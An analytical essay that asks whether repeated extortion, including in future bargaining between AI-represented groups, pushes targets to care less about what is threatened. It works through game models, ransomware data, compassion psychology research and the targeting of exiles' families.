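# Does extortion push people to care less about what they are protecting?

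## Why would a threatened owner want to care less?

Extortion is a threat to harm something the target values unless the target hands something over. The more the target values what is threatened, the more force the threat has. Anyone who faces extortion often enough therefore has a reason, though an ugly one, to care less. Writers on the long-run future have started to worry about this pressure because they expect much of that future to depend on bargains that very capable AI systems negotiate for groups that want different things.

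Suppose a group of people has a share of the world's resources and an AI system that obeys them perfectly. They love the old forest they live beside and the small town at its edge. A rival with an equally capable AI system threatens to burn both unless the group signs over a tenth of its holdings. The group's AI can estimate the odds, improve the fire defences and draft a reply, but its obedience doesn't reduce the attachment that gives the rival leverage. If anything, obedience makes that attachment count in the negotiation, because the AI does what the group wants and the group wants the forest standing.

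A little arithmetic shows where the pressure comes from. Let *v* be the loss to the group if forest and town burn, measured in the same units as its holdings. Let *p* be the chance that the rival really lights the fire after a refusal, and *c* the amount it asks for. If paying does buy safety, and the demand comes only once, the group does better to pay whenever *c* is less than *p* × *v*. With *v* at 100 and *p* at 0.3, the rival can get anything up to 30. If the group came to care half as much, the ceiling would drop to 15, and if it stopped caring altogether the rival could get nothing by this means. (Exactly as many trees burn, of course, if someone lights the fire anyway.)

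### What counts as extortion

The group in the example is an *owner* ("principal" in much of the literature), meaning the person or group an AI system acts for. It is a *human-centered* owner because it cares about particular people, places and ways of life as well as about gaining resources. A *growth maximizer*, by contrast, is an owner or AI system that values only expanding its own resources or power. A *delegate* is a person or AI system that bargains for an owner and may have different preferences. A *hostage* is anything the target values and the threatener can harm, so the forest is a hostage even though nobody has seized it.

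Some threats are not extortion. A country that promises to hit back if invaded is threatening its neighbour, but it asks only to be left alone. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) separates threats made to extort from threats that arise as a conflict escalates, and only the first kind matters here. Threats also constrain the people who make them. If the target refuses, the threatener must either follow through or lose credibility the next time, as a 2003 essay from CRInfo, an online library on conflict resolution, points out. The more the threatened act would harm the threatener, the more reason it has to fear a refusal, so a rival that can burn a forest with little harm to itself has little to fear.

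Extortion differs from an ordinary trade, even a hard bargain, in that it leaves one side wishing the other had never been around. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) give an example in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether Bob pays or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been around.

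Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to withhold something good. *Convergence and Compromise* says in a footnote that these threats are less worrying, because causing a specific harm usually gives more leverage than destroying a comparable good with the same resources. If that is right, the burning forest is one of the milder cases. Harsher threats work through the target's aversion to cruelty and suffering, so a target who wanted to be safe from them would have to stop minding both.

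### The strategy that costs too much to copy

The strategy-stealing assumption suggests that none of this should trouble an owner whose AI is as good as the rival's. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) formulates it as the claim that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI pursues ends people don't share, and influence is flexible if its holders can later use it for whatever they choose. If the rival invests, arms itself or settles new land, the group can tell its AI to do the same and keep its share.

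Christiano's essay also sets out exceptions, and four of them bear on threats. The clearest is human fragility. People need breathable air and a working food supply, so an AI system that needs neither can threaten to release a plague that it would survive. (Machines are fragile too, since they need power stations and chip factories.) The second is value-sensitive bargaining, in which two parties with equal resources may reach unequal terms because the terms can depend on what each of them wants and fears. Extortion is the obvious case. The third is recklessness, which makes this worse because a party that is less worried about wrecking everything can push further. The fourth is that people have preferences other than long-run influence, and they spend money on things like holidays and looking after their parents. If growth maximizers held 1% of the world's resources and put all of it into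 gaining influence, while everyone else put in a tenth of theirs, the maximizers would end up with about 9% of the influence.

Christiano granted that this last exception may give unaligned systems a "one-time advantage", but he did not think it was fatal because it "doesn't change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing". Wei Dai, a researcher, objected in the comments that this was too glib. If long-term preferences are the ones people would endorse on reflection, he argued, even a single setback could forfeit much of what the future might be worth. Christiano did not give up the assumption over the other exceptions either, as he had written the essay because he wanted to rely on the assumption in another argument. In his exchange with Dai, he said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which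 is a different failure from extortion.

In a more relevant comment, Wei Dai noted that people who use the phrase shift between two claims. The narrow claim is that humans can capture a similar amount of influence, and the stronger one adds that this would lead to an acceptable outcome. Under extortion, the first can be true while the second is false. A growth maximizer is hard to extort because it has little to lose apart from resources, though someone can still threaten its factories. A human-centered owner can copy that strength, but the only direct way is to become just as indifferent to everything besides resources. The owner would then keep its share of influence but no longer want to use it for the things that made it worth keeping.

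### What rare threats could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly hopeful that groups with different moral views could reach a very good future through trade, with each group getting most of what it wants. They see threats as one of the main things that could spoil this, and argue that even a small risk of someone carrying out a threat can reduce the expected value of such a future.

Their reason is that many moral views give bad things more weight than good things. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* considers a case where executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If good and bad weigh the same, even threats of the worst kind lower the value of the future by only two percentage points (99 parts good minus 1 part bad leaves 98). If bad weighs a hundred times as much, the same 1% slightly outweighs all the good, making the future worse than nothing. The 1% is an assumption, and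 the essay contains no estimate of how often anyone would carry out such threats. The calculation shows that how much executed threats matter depends heavily on a moral weighting that people disagree about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out. Existing law offers them limited protection, because it punishes many kinds of blackmail and duress but doesn't draw a line that would exclude every value-destroying threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They explain that public writing on threats is scarce partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, and researchers hesitate to spread their work.

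Both of these losses leave the target's values unchanged. Bob ends up poorer or the animals suffer, but he still cares about them. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the same argument, Forethought observes that some groups could modify themselves, or bind themselves in advance, in order to make threats. Technology that let a threatener rewrite its own motives would presumably let a target do the same, and a target under pressure would have an obvious reason to make itself care less about what is being threatened.

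### Power as dependence

Sociologists were asking what people do in the weaker position long before anyone applied the question to AI. Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and never to one party alone. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

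B's dependence on A rises with B's "motivational investment" in goals that A controls, and falls as B finds other ways to reach them. So how much B cares about those goals is one of the two things that determine A's power over B.

Emerson's own example, from 1962, is dated. A young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, but the only man who takes her out also sees other women. He notices his advantage and presses her for sex. She can ease the strain by revising her moral views, so that giving in no longer hurts, or she can stop wanting to date and turn to a career. Emerson called the first response cost reduction and insisted that it leaves the man's power unchanged, because she has got past one painful demand but is still vulnerable to the next. He called the second response withdrawal, and it reduces the man's power.

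The forest's owner, too, could change in either of two ways. It might come to feel that a tenth of its holdings was never worth much, or that the rival has some right to tribute. Paying would then bother it less, but the rival could demand tribute again next year. Or it might stop caring about the forest, so that threats against the forest would no longer work. Both changes alter the owner's values, but only the second protects it. An owner that drifts into the first has given up something it believed in and is still as exposed to extortion as before.

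Emerson thought a weaker party could restore the balance in four ways, and withdrawal, or caring less, is only one of them. The weaker party can also find other sources of what it wants, which for a forest might mean seed banks and plantings elsewhere. It can make the stronger party want something from the relationship, such as status, Emerson's usual example. Or weaker parties can band together so that the stronger one has nobody else to turn to. Emerson gave no general rule for predicting which of these would happen, but he treated caring less as a fallback. In his example of a child who loses interest in play because a domineering playmate keeps making demands, he supposed that this would happen if circumstances blocked the other three.

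Applying Emerson's equation to threats is an extension of it. Linda Molm (1997), in *Punishment and coercion*, pointed out that theorists of social exchange had confined themselves to relations in which people reward each other, and that Emerson had left punishment out without saying so. Part of the equation carries over well, because a rival who can burn the forest controls whether it survives, and the owner's attachment gives that control its force. The option of leaving does not carry over as well. A child can get away from a bad playmate by walking away, but the rival can still burn the forest after the owner breaks off all contact.

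Molm's research is also relevant to how often extortion would happen. In *The effects of coercion*, a later chapter of the same book, she reports that people in exchange relations seldom use coercive power. Being better able to punish did not by itself lead them to coerce, and fear of loss, dependence on the other party and norms of fairness all held them back. Her subjects had ongoing relations to protect, so her findings are most reassuring about rivals who need each other. A growth maximizer that wanted only the owner's resources would have less to fear from a quarrel and might not care about fairness.

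### Three ways to care less

An owner can reduce its exposure to extortion in three ways. It can change its own feelings, by training them or, with future technology, by editing them. It can keep its feelings and send a delegate who cares less about the forest to negotiate with the rival. Or it can write the forest off, treating it as already gone, so that threats against it no longer affect any decision. People who write something off may still love it, as mourners do, but they no longer act on that love.

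Two other responses are easy to confuse with these, but neither changes what the owner values. An owner may *pretend* not to care, but this protects it only while the rival believes the act, and a fire would hurt as much as ever. Or it may *refuse while still caring*, accepting that it could lose the forest because it doesn't want to be the sort of owner that pays. Baumann's proposed surrogate goal, a meaningless extra aim for threats to target, is also meant to leave the original values in place.

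One way to tell these owners apart is to consider what each would do if there were no rival and a small effort would save the forest from beetles. The owner that only pretends not to care makes the effort, and so does the one that refuses to pay. The owner that has changed itself sees no reason to. The owner that has written the forest off probably doesn't check for beetles, because it has stopped keeping track of the forest. The owner with a delegate still sends someone if the delegate only answers threats, but if the delegate also runs the estate, perhaps nobody goes.

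### The erosion argument, step by step

The worry is that one of these defences leads to *value erosion*, a lasting drop in how much an owner cares about something, and a drop the owner would have rejected beforehand. The full argument is as follows.

1. Human-centered owners have attachments that others can harm, and growth maximizers have far fewer.
2. An obedient AI system does not remove this weakness, because it serves the attachments its owner has.
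3. Rivals extort such owners repeatedly, and both paying and refusing are expensive.
4. Caring less, in any of the three ways, makes the owner a less profitable target.
5. Other defences fail or cost more, so owners under pressure choose indifference or slide into it.
6. The indifference does not stay where the owner put it. It outlasts the threats, or spreads from the bargaining table to the owner and from one hostage to others.
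7. Owners therefore keep their resources and lose the values for which they wanted them.

A variant replaces the choice in step 5 with competition, in which owners with fewer attachments outlast the rest. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* describes a similar possibility, using the term "locust-like" value systems.

None of these authors states the whole chain. The first two steps draw on Christiano's exceptions. The third draws on Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about threats, but they don't say how often threats would occur, and Molm's findings count somewhat against this step. Step 4 extends Emerson's idea of withdrawal to coercion. Step 5 requires his other three remedies to fail, and he never claimed that they generally do. Step 6 has the least support, because the bargaining logic doesn't imply that indifference adopted for one purpose must spread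 to the rest of a person's life. The setting is also hypothetical. Nobody today owns a perfectly obedient AI system that looks after their share of the long-run future, so any evidence for the later steps has to come from people who faced older kinds of threat.

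## Does caring less stop the threats?

Step 4 of the erosion argument is that an owner who cares less is a less profitable target. But a rival can keep extorting the owner as long as doing so makes any profit, so the owner needs to know how far its concern would have to fall before the threats stopped.

In an illustrative model, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, an owner has ten forests and values each as much as 100 units of money. Threatening one forest costs a rival 10 units, however the owner responds. The rival demands a sum, which the owner can pay or refuse but not negotiate. If the owner pays, the rival leaves the forest alone. If the owner refuses, the rival burns it with probability 0.5.

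Refusing would cost the owner 50 per forest on average, so it will pay up to 50 for each, or 500 in all. The rival clears 40 on every threat. As the owner comes to care less, the figures change like this:

| Value of each forest to the owner | Most the owner will pay per threat | Rival's profit per threat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 25 | 12.50 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 19 | 9.50 | −0.50 |

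An owner who cares half as much saves 250 but faces just as many threats, because each one still earns the rival 15. Threatening the owner is profitable even if it cares only a quarter as much as before. The threats stop only when the owner's valuation drops below 20.

With *v* and *p* as before, and *k* for what the rival loses by making a threat, extortion benefits the rival whenever *p* × *v* is greater than *k*, so the threats stop once *v* < *k*/*p*. How much of its attachment the owner would have to give up therefore depends on two facts about the rival: how much it loses by making a threat and how likely it is to follow through.

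The same pattern appears in an old model of kidnapping. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, had a kidnapper demand a ransom *D* and the hostage's family reply with an offer *C*, which could be lower. Killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing, but Selten assumed that a low offer might provoke him to do it anyway, with probability *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping Model*, restate his solution. If *W* is the family's loss when the hostage dies and *q* is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, his best demand is

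$$D^* = \frac{a}{1+a}\cdot\frac{W}{1-q}$$

The kidnapper goes ahead only if *aW*/(1 + *a*) is greater than *qX*, where *X* is what he loses if the police catch him after he has released the hostage. With *a* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 and *X* = 100, a family whose *W* is 100 faces a demand of about 37. If *W* is 50, the demand falls to about 18.5, but kidnapping still pays. It stops paying only when *W* is below 30. This threshold comes from the risk of capture, since Selten set the cost of preparing the crime at zero.

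*To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts Selten's game to ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In this version, *W* falls to almost nothing if the victim has a recent backup. A victim with a backup may value the files as much as ever, but no longer stands to lose them. Ransomware can therefore show how extortionists react when their threats weaken, but not whether victims' values erode, because these victims protected themselves without caring less.

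### Seen and unseen indifference

Suppose the owner has trained itself down to a valuation of 19. If the rival can see this, it makes no threats. The owner keeps its 500 and all ten forests stand. If nothing else ever tests its attachment, the owner is better off even by its old valuation.

Other things will probably test it, though. A timber company that offers 20 for a forest can now have it, which is a loss of 80 by the old valuation. If the company buys all ten, the owner receives 200 for what it once valued at 1,000. An honest buyer has then done more damage than a round of extortion would have. The owner will also let a forest die of beetles when saving it would cost 20. (It would still spend 18, so it hasn't quite reached the state of the owner who sees no reason to bother.)

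Now suppose the rival can't see that the owner values the forests less. It keeps demanding 50 per forest, and the owner, who would pay 9.50 at most, refuses all ten demands. Five forests burn on average. The owner now counts that as a loss of only 95, but by its old valuation it lost 500, the same amount it would have cost to pay. It would also now sell the five surviving forests for 20 each. Caring less was supposed to stop the threats, but the owner has taken these losses and the threats continue.

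The rival has also done badly, spending 100 on threats and collecting nothing, so it has a reason to learn from the refusals. Suppose it threatens one forest at a time, starts out 90% sure that the owner still cares, and thinks even a caring owner would refuse half the time on principle. Each refusal makes it less sure. After the fourth, it is only 36% sure, and the expected return from another demand for 50 would no longer cover the cost of the threat. Refusals can therefore reveal hidden indifference, but by that point two forests have burned on average.

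That works only if the rival is watching this particular owner. An extortionist who attacks thousands of strangers learns how they respond as a group. In the model, a demand for 50 covers its cost as long as more than one owner in five would pay it, so nearly four-fifths of owners could become indifferent without preventing a single threat. Cartwright and colleagues derive a similar result for ransomware. When a criminal can't tell which victims value their files highly, and the gap between high and low valuations is wide enough, he may do best to set a ransom that only the high-value victims will pay. The others refuse and lose their files. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020), another game-theoretic treatment, likewise finds that victims who place a low value on their files do best to discard them.

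Even an extortionist who has set the most profitable price can be refused that often. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, show that if the number of willing payers falls in a straight line as the price rises, the most profitable single ransom is one that fewer than half the victims will pay. A criminal can earn more by adjusting the price to each victim, using clues from the victim's machine such as its age and the number of files it holds. Better information would spare victims who really are indifferent and raise the price for the rest.

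Hidden indifference has some value to potential targets as a group. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) describes an earlier study of attacks that combine encryption with data theft. In that study, attackers asked for less and earned less when they didn't know how much victims valued their data. In the forest model, if half of all owners are secretly indifferent, the rival's average profit per threat drops from 40 to 15. Everyone the rival might threaten shares this benefit, but the owners who refuse suffer most of the fires.

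### How the rival can respond

So far the rival has either repeated its threats or given up, but a rival that lives on extortion has other options. The simplest is to threaten whatever the owner still values. Suppose the owner makes itself care less about five of its ten forests but still values the other five at 100 each. The rival stops threatening the first five and keeps collecting 50 for each of the others. The owner now pays 250 instead of 500, but its reason for caring less about the first five applies equally to the rest. If it comes to care less about those too, the rival can still threaten the town.

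Ransomware gangs have changed what they threaten. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) recounts that in 2020 and 2021 most attackers relied on encrypting critical systems. Early in 2021 the gang CL0P instead stole data from more than a hundred organisations through a flaw in one widely used product and threatened to expose it, without encrypting anything. Coveware, which sells help to ransomware victims, estimates that close to a quarter of them paid. *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that by June 2026 data theft was behind most ransomware claims.

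A backup protects a company from losing its files, but not from having strangers read them. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* says that 30% of ransomware victims with fully viable backups paid anyway, citing a report by the firms S-RM and FGS on more than 800 security incidents in 2025. Coveware argues that the substitute threat, mass data theft, is now losing its force too. It says the tactic worked early on partly because victims in 2021 had little confidence that they could work out what the thieves had taken, and many saw payment as a practical way to make the problem disappear.

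The rival's second option is to enlarge the threat, which does more to undermine the idea of a safe level of indifference. The threshold of 20 applies to each threat, and one threat can cover several forests. If a single threat costing 10 can cover all ten forests, an owner who values each at 19 stands to lose 190 and will pay up to 95. To be safe from that threat, the owner would have to value each forest at less than 2, so that all ten together are worth less than 20. With a hundred forests, the limit falls to 0.20 each. A rival that can add forests to a threat at the same cost can therefore push the safe valuation as close to zero as it likes.

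Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that making threats costly may deter threateners, or lead them to make fewer, bigger threats with bigger demands. Ransomware payments in 2025 look a little like the second outcome. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, the analytics firm Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29% in a year, while the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Chainalysis suggests that attackers may be raising payments by contacting victims' employees and customers and by searching stolen data for material that makes their threats more pointed.

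These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The median payment would rise even without tougher threats if the victims who stopped paying were mostly those who used to pay small sums. S-RM and FGS also found the opposite trend in their own cases, with the share of victims who paid rising from 14% to 24%. The two sources give similar payment rates for 2025, and their trends presumably differ because they count different victims.

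A threatener's third option is to punish the change of values. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls a change of values "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats less attractive, and deliberately learning to care less clearly qualifies. Such a change costs threateners money, so they may want to discourage it. They would direct the punishment at the original goal, because the target still cares about that goal while deciding whether to change. For example, if an owner is gradually learning not to care about forests, a rival can burn one for every month the training continues, while the owner still cares.

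In the model, the worst the rival can do is burn all ten forests, a loss of 1,000 by the old valuation. That equals two rounds of payments, so an owner who expected many more rounds might persist anyway. Burning all the forests would leave the rival with nothing to use for extortion, so it would make sense mainly as a warning to other owners. Baumann says the argument isn't conclusive and that some hostile moves could turn out to be valuable.

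But the fear of punishment could do harm even if no rival ever punishes anyone, because it gives the owner a reason to change in secret. Threats will continue while the change is secret, so to stop them the owner would have to reveal it afterwards and hope that the rival believed it. Baumann points out that a threatener may mistake a real change of values for a ruse. If the target has adopted a surrogate goal, that mistake leaves it no worse off than before, because it still has the old goal and responds to threats against that goal as it always did. An owner who has got rid of the old goal would refuse the threat, and the rival might then burn the forest.

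A public commitment never to pay could also provoke punishment. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) observe in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that such commitments harm the threatener, whereas surrogate goals don't.

### Where the process stops

An owner that starts to care less doesn't have to end up caring about nothing. If each threat covers one forest and the rival can see the owner's values, the owner can stop at 19. It also has no reason to care less about things the rival can't harm. The pressure to care less continues only while the rival can reach something the owner values enough to make a threat worthwhile.

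That cost is probably the most important assumption. If it rises from 10 to 40, the threats stop once the owner's valuation falls to 80, so the owner gives up a fifth of its attachment instead of four-fifths. If it is above 50, the threats stop even while the owner values every forest at 100. If it is only 1, the valuation has to fall below 2. The pressure towards indifference should therefore be strong if capable AI systems greatly reduce the cost of making threats, but slight if defences and penalties keep pace.

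*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of how a target can raise the cost of carrying out a threat. Alice has a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, so pressing it hurts him 20 times as much as it hurts her. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Pressing her button would then lose her $2,500 and him $11,000, a ratio of 4.4. This makes Bob a much worse target, even though he cares about his money as much as before. Baumann suggests that ways to retaliate, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

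Iqbal and colleagues explain that in Selten's game, a higher chance that police capture the kidnapper raises the ransom, because a family that expects to get its money back is willing to pay more. It also lowers the kidnapper's expected gain, and if the chance is high enough, he doesn't kidnap anyone.

The chance that the rival follows through also matters. If the rival could guarantee that it would, the safe valuation in the forest model would fall from 20 to 10. If nobody believed the rival would ever burn anything, the owner could care any amount and pay nothing. Cartwright and colleagues find the same in their version of the kidnapping game, where a criminal with no reputation for irrational destruction can't extract any ransom.

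Baumann expects that advanced AI systems might run faithful simulations of one another, and a rival that could do this would be able to tell whether an owner's indifference was real. That would remove the worst case, in which the rival burns the forests because it believes the owner still cares about them. It is less clear whether this ability would help targets overall. Baumann considers two agents who can read each other's source code and finds no obvious solution. The target might show that it will never give in, but the threatener might also show that it will always carry out its threats.

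The model also covers only a single round. When threats repeat, giving in encourages the next demand, so an owner who still loves its forests may refuse a price it would have paid to end a single threat. Repeated threats therefore weaken the link the arithmetic assumes between how much the owner cares and how much it will pay. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues base their analysis on willingness to pay alone, and note that a victim who values her files at $1,000 but won't deal with criminals may have a willingness to pay of zero. A rival who knew this would have no more reason to threaten her than if she had never cared about the files.

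## Can people make themselves care less, and does the indifference spread?

Payment is a poor guide to what people care about, since victims can refuse to pay for things they value. The owner of a threatened forest can change in three ways, which the arithmetic of extortion doesn't distinguish. The owner can *feel* less, so that the thought of the forest burning no longer hurts. The owner can *act* less, by paying less, protecting less or keeping quiet. Or the owner can *value* the forest less, and so be willing to give it up for little even if nobody were threatening it. The erosion argument requires a lasting fall in how much the owner values the forest. Feeling less or acting less doesn't establish that, because a surgeon who feels nothing during an operation still wants the patient to live, and people stop acting for many reasons, including having run out of things to try.

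Most of the relevant research measures feeling or action, which are much easier to observe than value.

### Turning compassion down

Psychologists use the term emotion regulation for the ways people influence their own emotions. People can intervene early, for instance by looking away from an upsetting scene or thinking about it in technical terms, to keep the emotion from developing. Or they can let it arise and then try to control how they express it and act on it.

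People often feel less, or help less, when eight people are suffering than when one is. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, describes this pattern as common in the literature and notes that researchers explain it differently. One explanation is that people respond emotionally to individuals but hardly to groups. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) proposes instead that people expect a group's needs to be expensive or overwhelming, and limit their compassion to protect themselves. If so, people already make themselves care less in some situations, much as the threatened owner is considering doing.

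They first checked that groups seem costlier to help than one person. Sixty-one students read about either one child or eight from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war, and rated how costly it would be to help. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.31 for one child and 4.47 for eight.

In Experiment 1, 120 students saw the same photographs, with names and ages. Half learned in advance that they would have to say how much they would donate. All then rated their compassion. Among those who saw eight children, students who expected the donation question reported less compassion than those who didn't. Expecting the question made no detectable difference among students who saw one child.

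Other researchers have cited this result as evidence that people choose how much compassion to feel, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Students who expected to be asked for money felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 28% of the time if there were no real difference). Students who heard nothing about money felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and expecting a request for money removed that extra compassion.

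In Experiment 2, sixty students saw one, four or eight children and spent a minute moving a slider to show how upset they were, knowing that a donation question would follow. Only those who later reported little difficulty managing their emotions were less upset by groups than by a single child. Their distress about groups stayed fairly low throughout the minute. Cameron and Payne concluded that these students had stopped the emotion from developing, because their distress would have risen and then fallen if they had felt it fully before suppressing it.

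In Experiment 3, Cameron and Payne told half of 112 students to adopt "a detached and unemotional attitude" and the other half to let their feelings come. By the end of the minute, detached students who saw eight children were less upset than those who saw one, while the other students showed no reliable difference. Cameron and Payne regarded this as their strongest evidence. For an owner hoping to train itself to care less, the more relevant comparison is between detached and undetached students who saw the same number of children. A minute under the instruction had no significant effect there, either with one child (*p* = 0.89) or with eight (*p* = 0.32). The difference became significant only when Cameron and Payne compared the detached students who saw eight children with all the other groups combined.

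### A replication that failed

*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög, Dickert and colleagues, 2022) repeated Experiment 1 online with 1,177 American adults, using the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not their instructions mentioned a donation. The interaction on which the original argument depended did not appear in compassion (*p* = 0.91), hypothetical donations or mood. If anything, people felt worse after seeing eight children.

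The original experiment had about 30 students in each group and the replication had about 300, so the replication deserves more weight. But it doesn't cleanly refute the original, because the two conditions may have differed very little in what people expected to pay. Nearly 59% of the people whose instructions never mentioned money expected a request anyway, and a third of those who had read about one said they didn't expect it. Hagman and colleagues also compared participants by their stated expectations and still didn't find the effect. Those who expected a request felt slightly *more* compassion than those who didn't.

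One member of the team, Paul Slovic, is also a leading proponent of the rival explanation, that emotions respond poorly to groups. The team did not repeat the second or third experiment, but they gave some participants a short version of the questionnaire on managing emotions. They found no sign that people skilled at managing their emotions responded differently to the number of children, which counts somewhat against Experiment 2 as well.

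So the evidence that people reduce their compassion when it might cost them money is shaky, and it is about what people feel. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic, Mayorga and colleagues, 2014) uses that term for declines in both feeling and helping, but neither decline would show that someone values eight lives less than one. Cameron and Payne find the pattern interesting because people's behaviour departs from principles they explicitly hold. A student can be less upset about eight children than about one and still think every child matters equally.

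### From feelings to principles

Step 6 of the erosion argument says that indifference adopted for one purpose will spread to others. There is a hint of this in Experiment 3, where students filled in a questionnaire about their general mood after the slider task. Those who had tried to stay detached from eight children reported less intense emotions, pleasant and unpleasant combined, than those who had let themselves feel (4.36 against 4.97). With one child there was no difference. Perhaps the effort of suppressing one feeling dulled the rest. But the test of whether the number of children mattered was only borderline (*p* = 0.09), and the students answered within minutes of seeing the photographs.

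Cameron and Payne studied something closer to values in *The cost of callousness* (2012). They showed participants 15 images of people such as the homeless, crying babies and victims of war and famine. One group tried not to feel sympathy, another tried not to feel distress, and a third let themselves feel whatever came up. Everyone then answered questions about how central morality was to their identity and whether people should always follow moral rules.

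In *Suppressing Feelings of Compassion Makes People Feel Less Moral*, a summary for the public, the Association for Psychological Science said that people who suppress compassion "lose a bit of their commitment to morality". The abstract of Cameron and Payne's paper describes a narrower finding. Among people who had suppressed compassion, those who still saw morality as central to who they were tended to think that moral rules could be broken, while those who still thought the rules always held tended to see morality as less central to themselves. Cameron and Payne attribute this to a conflict between seeing oneself as moral and having just refused to sympathise, which people ease by treating either morality as less central or its rules as more flexible. The groups that suppressed distress or felt freely showed no such trade-off, so suppressing an unpleasant feeling doesn't seem to be enough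 to cause it.

This is the closest laboratory evidence for the spread that step 6 requires. An owner that had numbed itself to the forest's fate might protect its good opinion of itself by deciding that promises to look after forests were never that strict. But two answers can trade off against each other without the average of either one falling. The questions were also about morality in general, and the participants answered them just after the slideshow. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone came to value homeless people or war victims less, or that the change in attitude lasted into the following week.

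By contrast, people who manage their emotions in healthy ways tend to have slightly more compassion (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match) and slightly less distress at other people's suffering (−0.12). These figures come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotion Regulation and Social Affect*, which pooled results from 58 samples. Hagman and colleagues likewise found more compassion among people who had less difficulty managing their emotions. These correlations don't show whether managing emotions well increases compassion or compassion helps people manage their emotions. Still, they suggest that training could reduce the panic that makes an owner give in when someone threatens the forest, without making the owner care less about it.

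Extortion that goes on for years might wear people down in ways that a minute in a laboratory can't. Cameron and Payne cite research on professional caregivers, who tend to report more "compassion fatigue", or reduced sensitivity to the people they look after, when they have more people to look after. Some psychologists think caregivers stifle their compassion to avoid exhaustion, but the caregivers may simply be exhausted. A nurse who feels little at the end of a double shift may still do the job because she thinks it matters.

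An owner could also lose track of what it values by avoiding reminders of it. Cameron and Payne describe a 1994 study by Shaw, Batson and Todd in which people who expected helping to require a large commitment protected themselves from the feeling by choosing to hear the less emotional version of an appeal. An owner that stopped reading reports about its forest might care about it as much as ever and still fail to notice the beetles.

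### When a government threatens the family

Nobody threatened the students in these experiments, and the children in the photographs were strangers to them. Dissidents who have fled abroad face something much closer to the extortion in the model. Their governments can't easily reach them, so officials threaten the parents and siblings who stayed behind.

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, lists punishing exiles' relatives and friends among the most common tactics of transnational repression (governments' attempts to control critics beyond their borders) in its *TNR Watch* of September 5, 2023. It gives the example of a family in the United States who sued the Saudi government over a commercial dispute. Three years later, Saudi police arrested five of their relatives. A separate Freedom House essay divides the tactic's uses into punishment, deterrence,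 compellence (forcing someone to do something) and control. Pure punishment isn't extortion, because it comes with no demand, though it can make the threat behind a later demand more believable. According to the essay, digital surveillance also helps states quickly identify exiles' ties to people at home. In the terms of the forest model, this makes threats easier to make.

*Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022) combined 246 interviews with activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya who lived abroad. Their governments had beaten or jailed their relatives, harassed them at home, forced them to denounce the activist on television, made them lose their jobs, or stopped them from travelling. In a 2017 survey at BBC Persian, 85 journalists, more than half the staff, said the Iranian authorities had interrogated their relatives. The authorities held one journalist's sister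 in solitary confinement for 17 days to pressure the journalist into being questioned over Skype.

Moss and colleagues found that exiles' responses depended on how committed they were to political work and how much support they had in their new country. Those with little of either kept quiet, those with plenty of both spoke out openly, and those who were committed but had little support looked for compromises, such as censoring themselves or cutting ties. The interviews are better evidence of why exiles responded as they did than of how common each response was, because the researchers had recruited activists for separate projects and would mostly have missed people who fell silent and never spoke again.

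An exile who keeps quiet to protect relatives has done what the extortionist demanded. One Libyan-Canadian woman recalled that her father wouldn't let her discuss the dictator Muammar Gaddafi online or with friends, in case it endangered the family in Libya. He held back from politics because he still cared about his relatives. If such families came to care less about anything, it was probably politics. Moss and colleagues describe silence as self-reinforcing, because people who avoid politics never meet the groups that could have helped them speak out. The erosion argument is about caring less for the hostage, but people who keep giving in may also lose interest in whatever they keep giving up.

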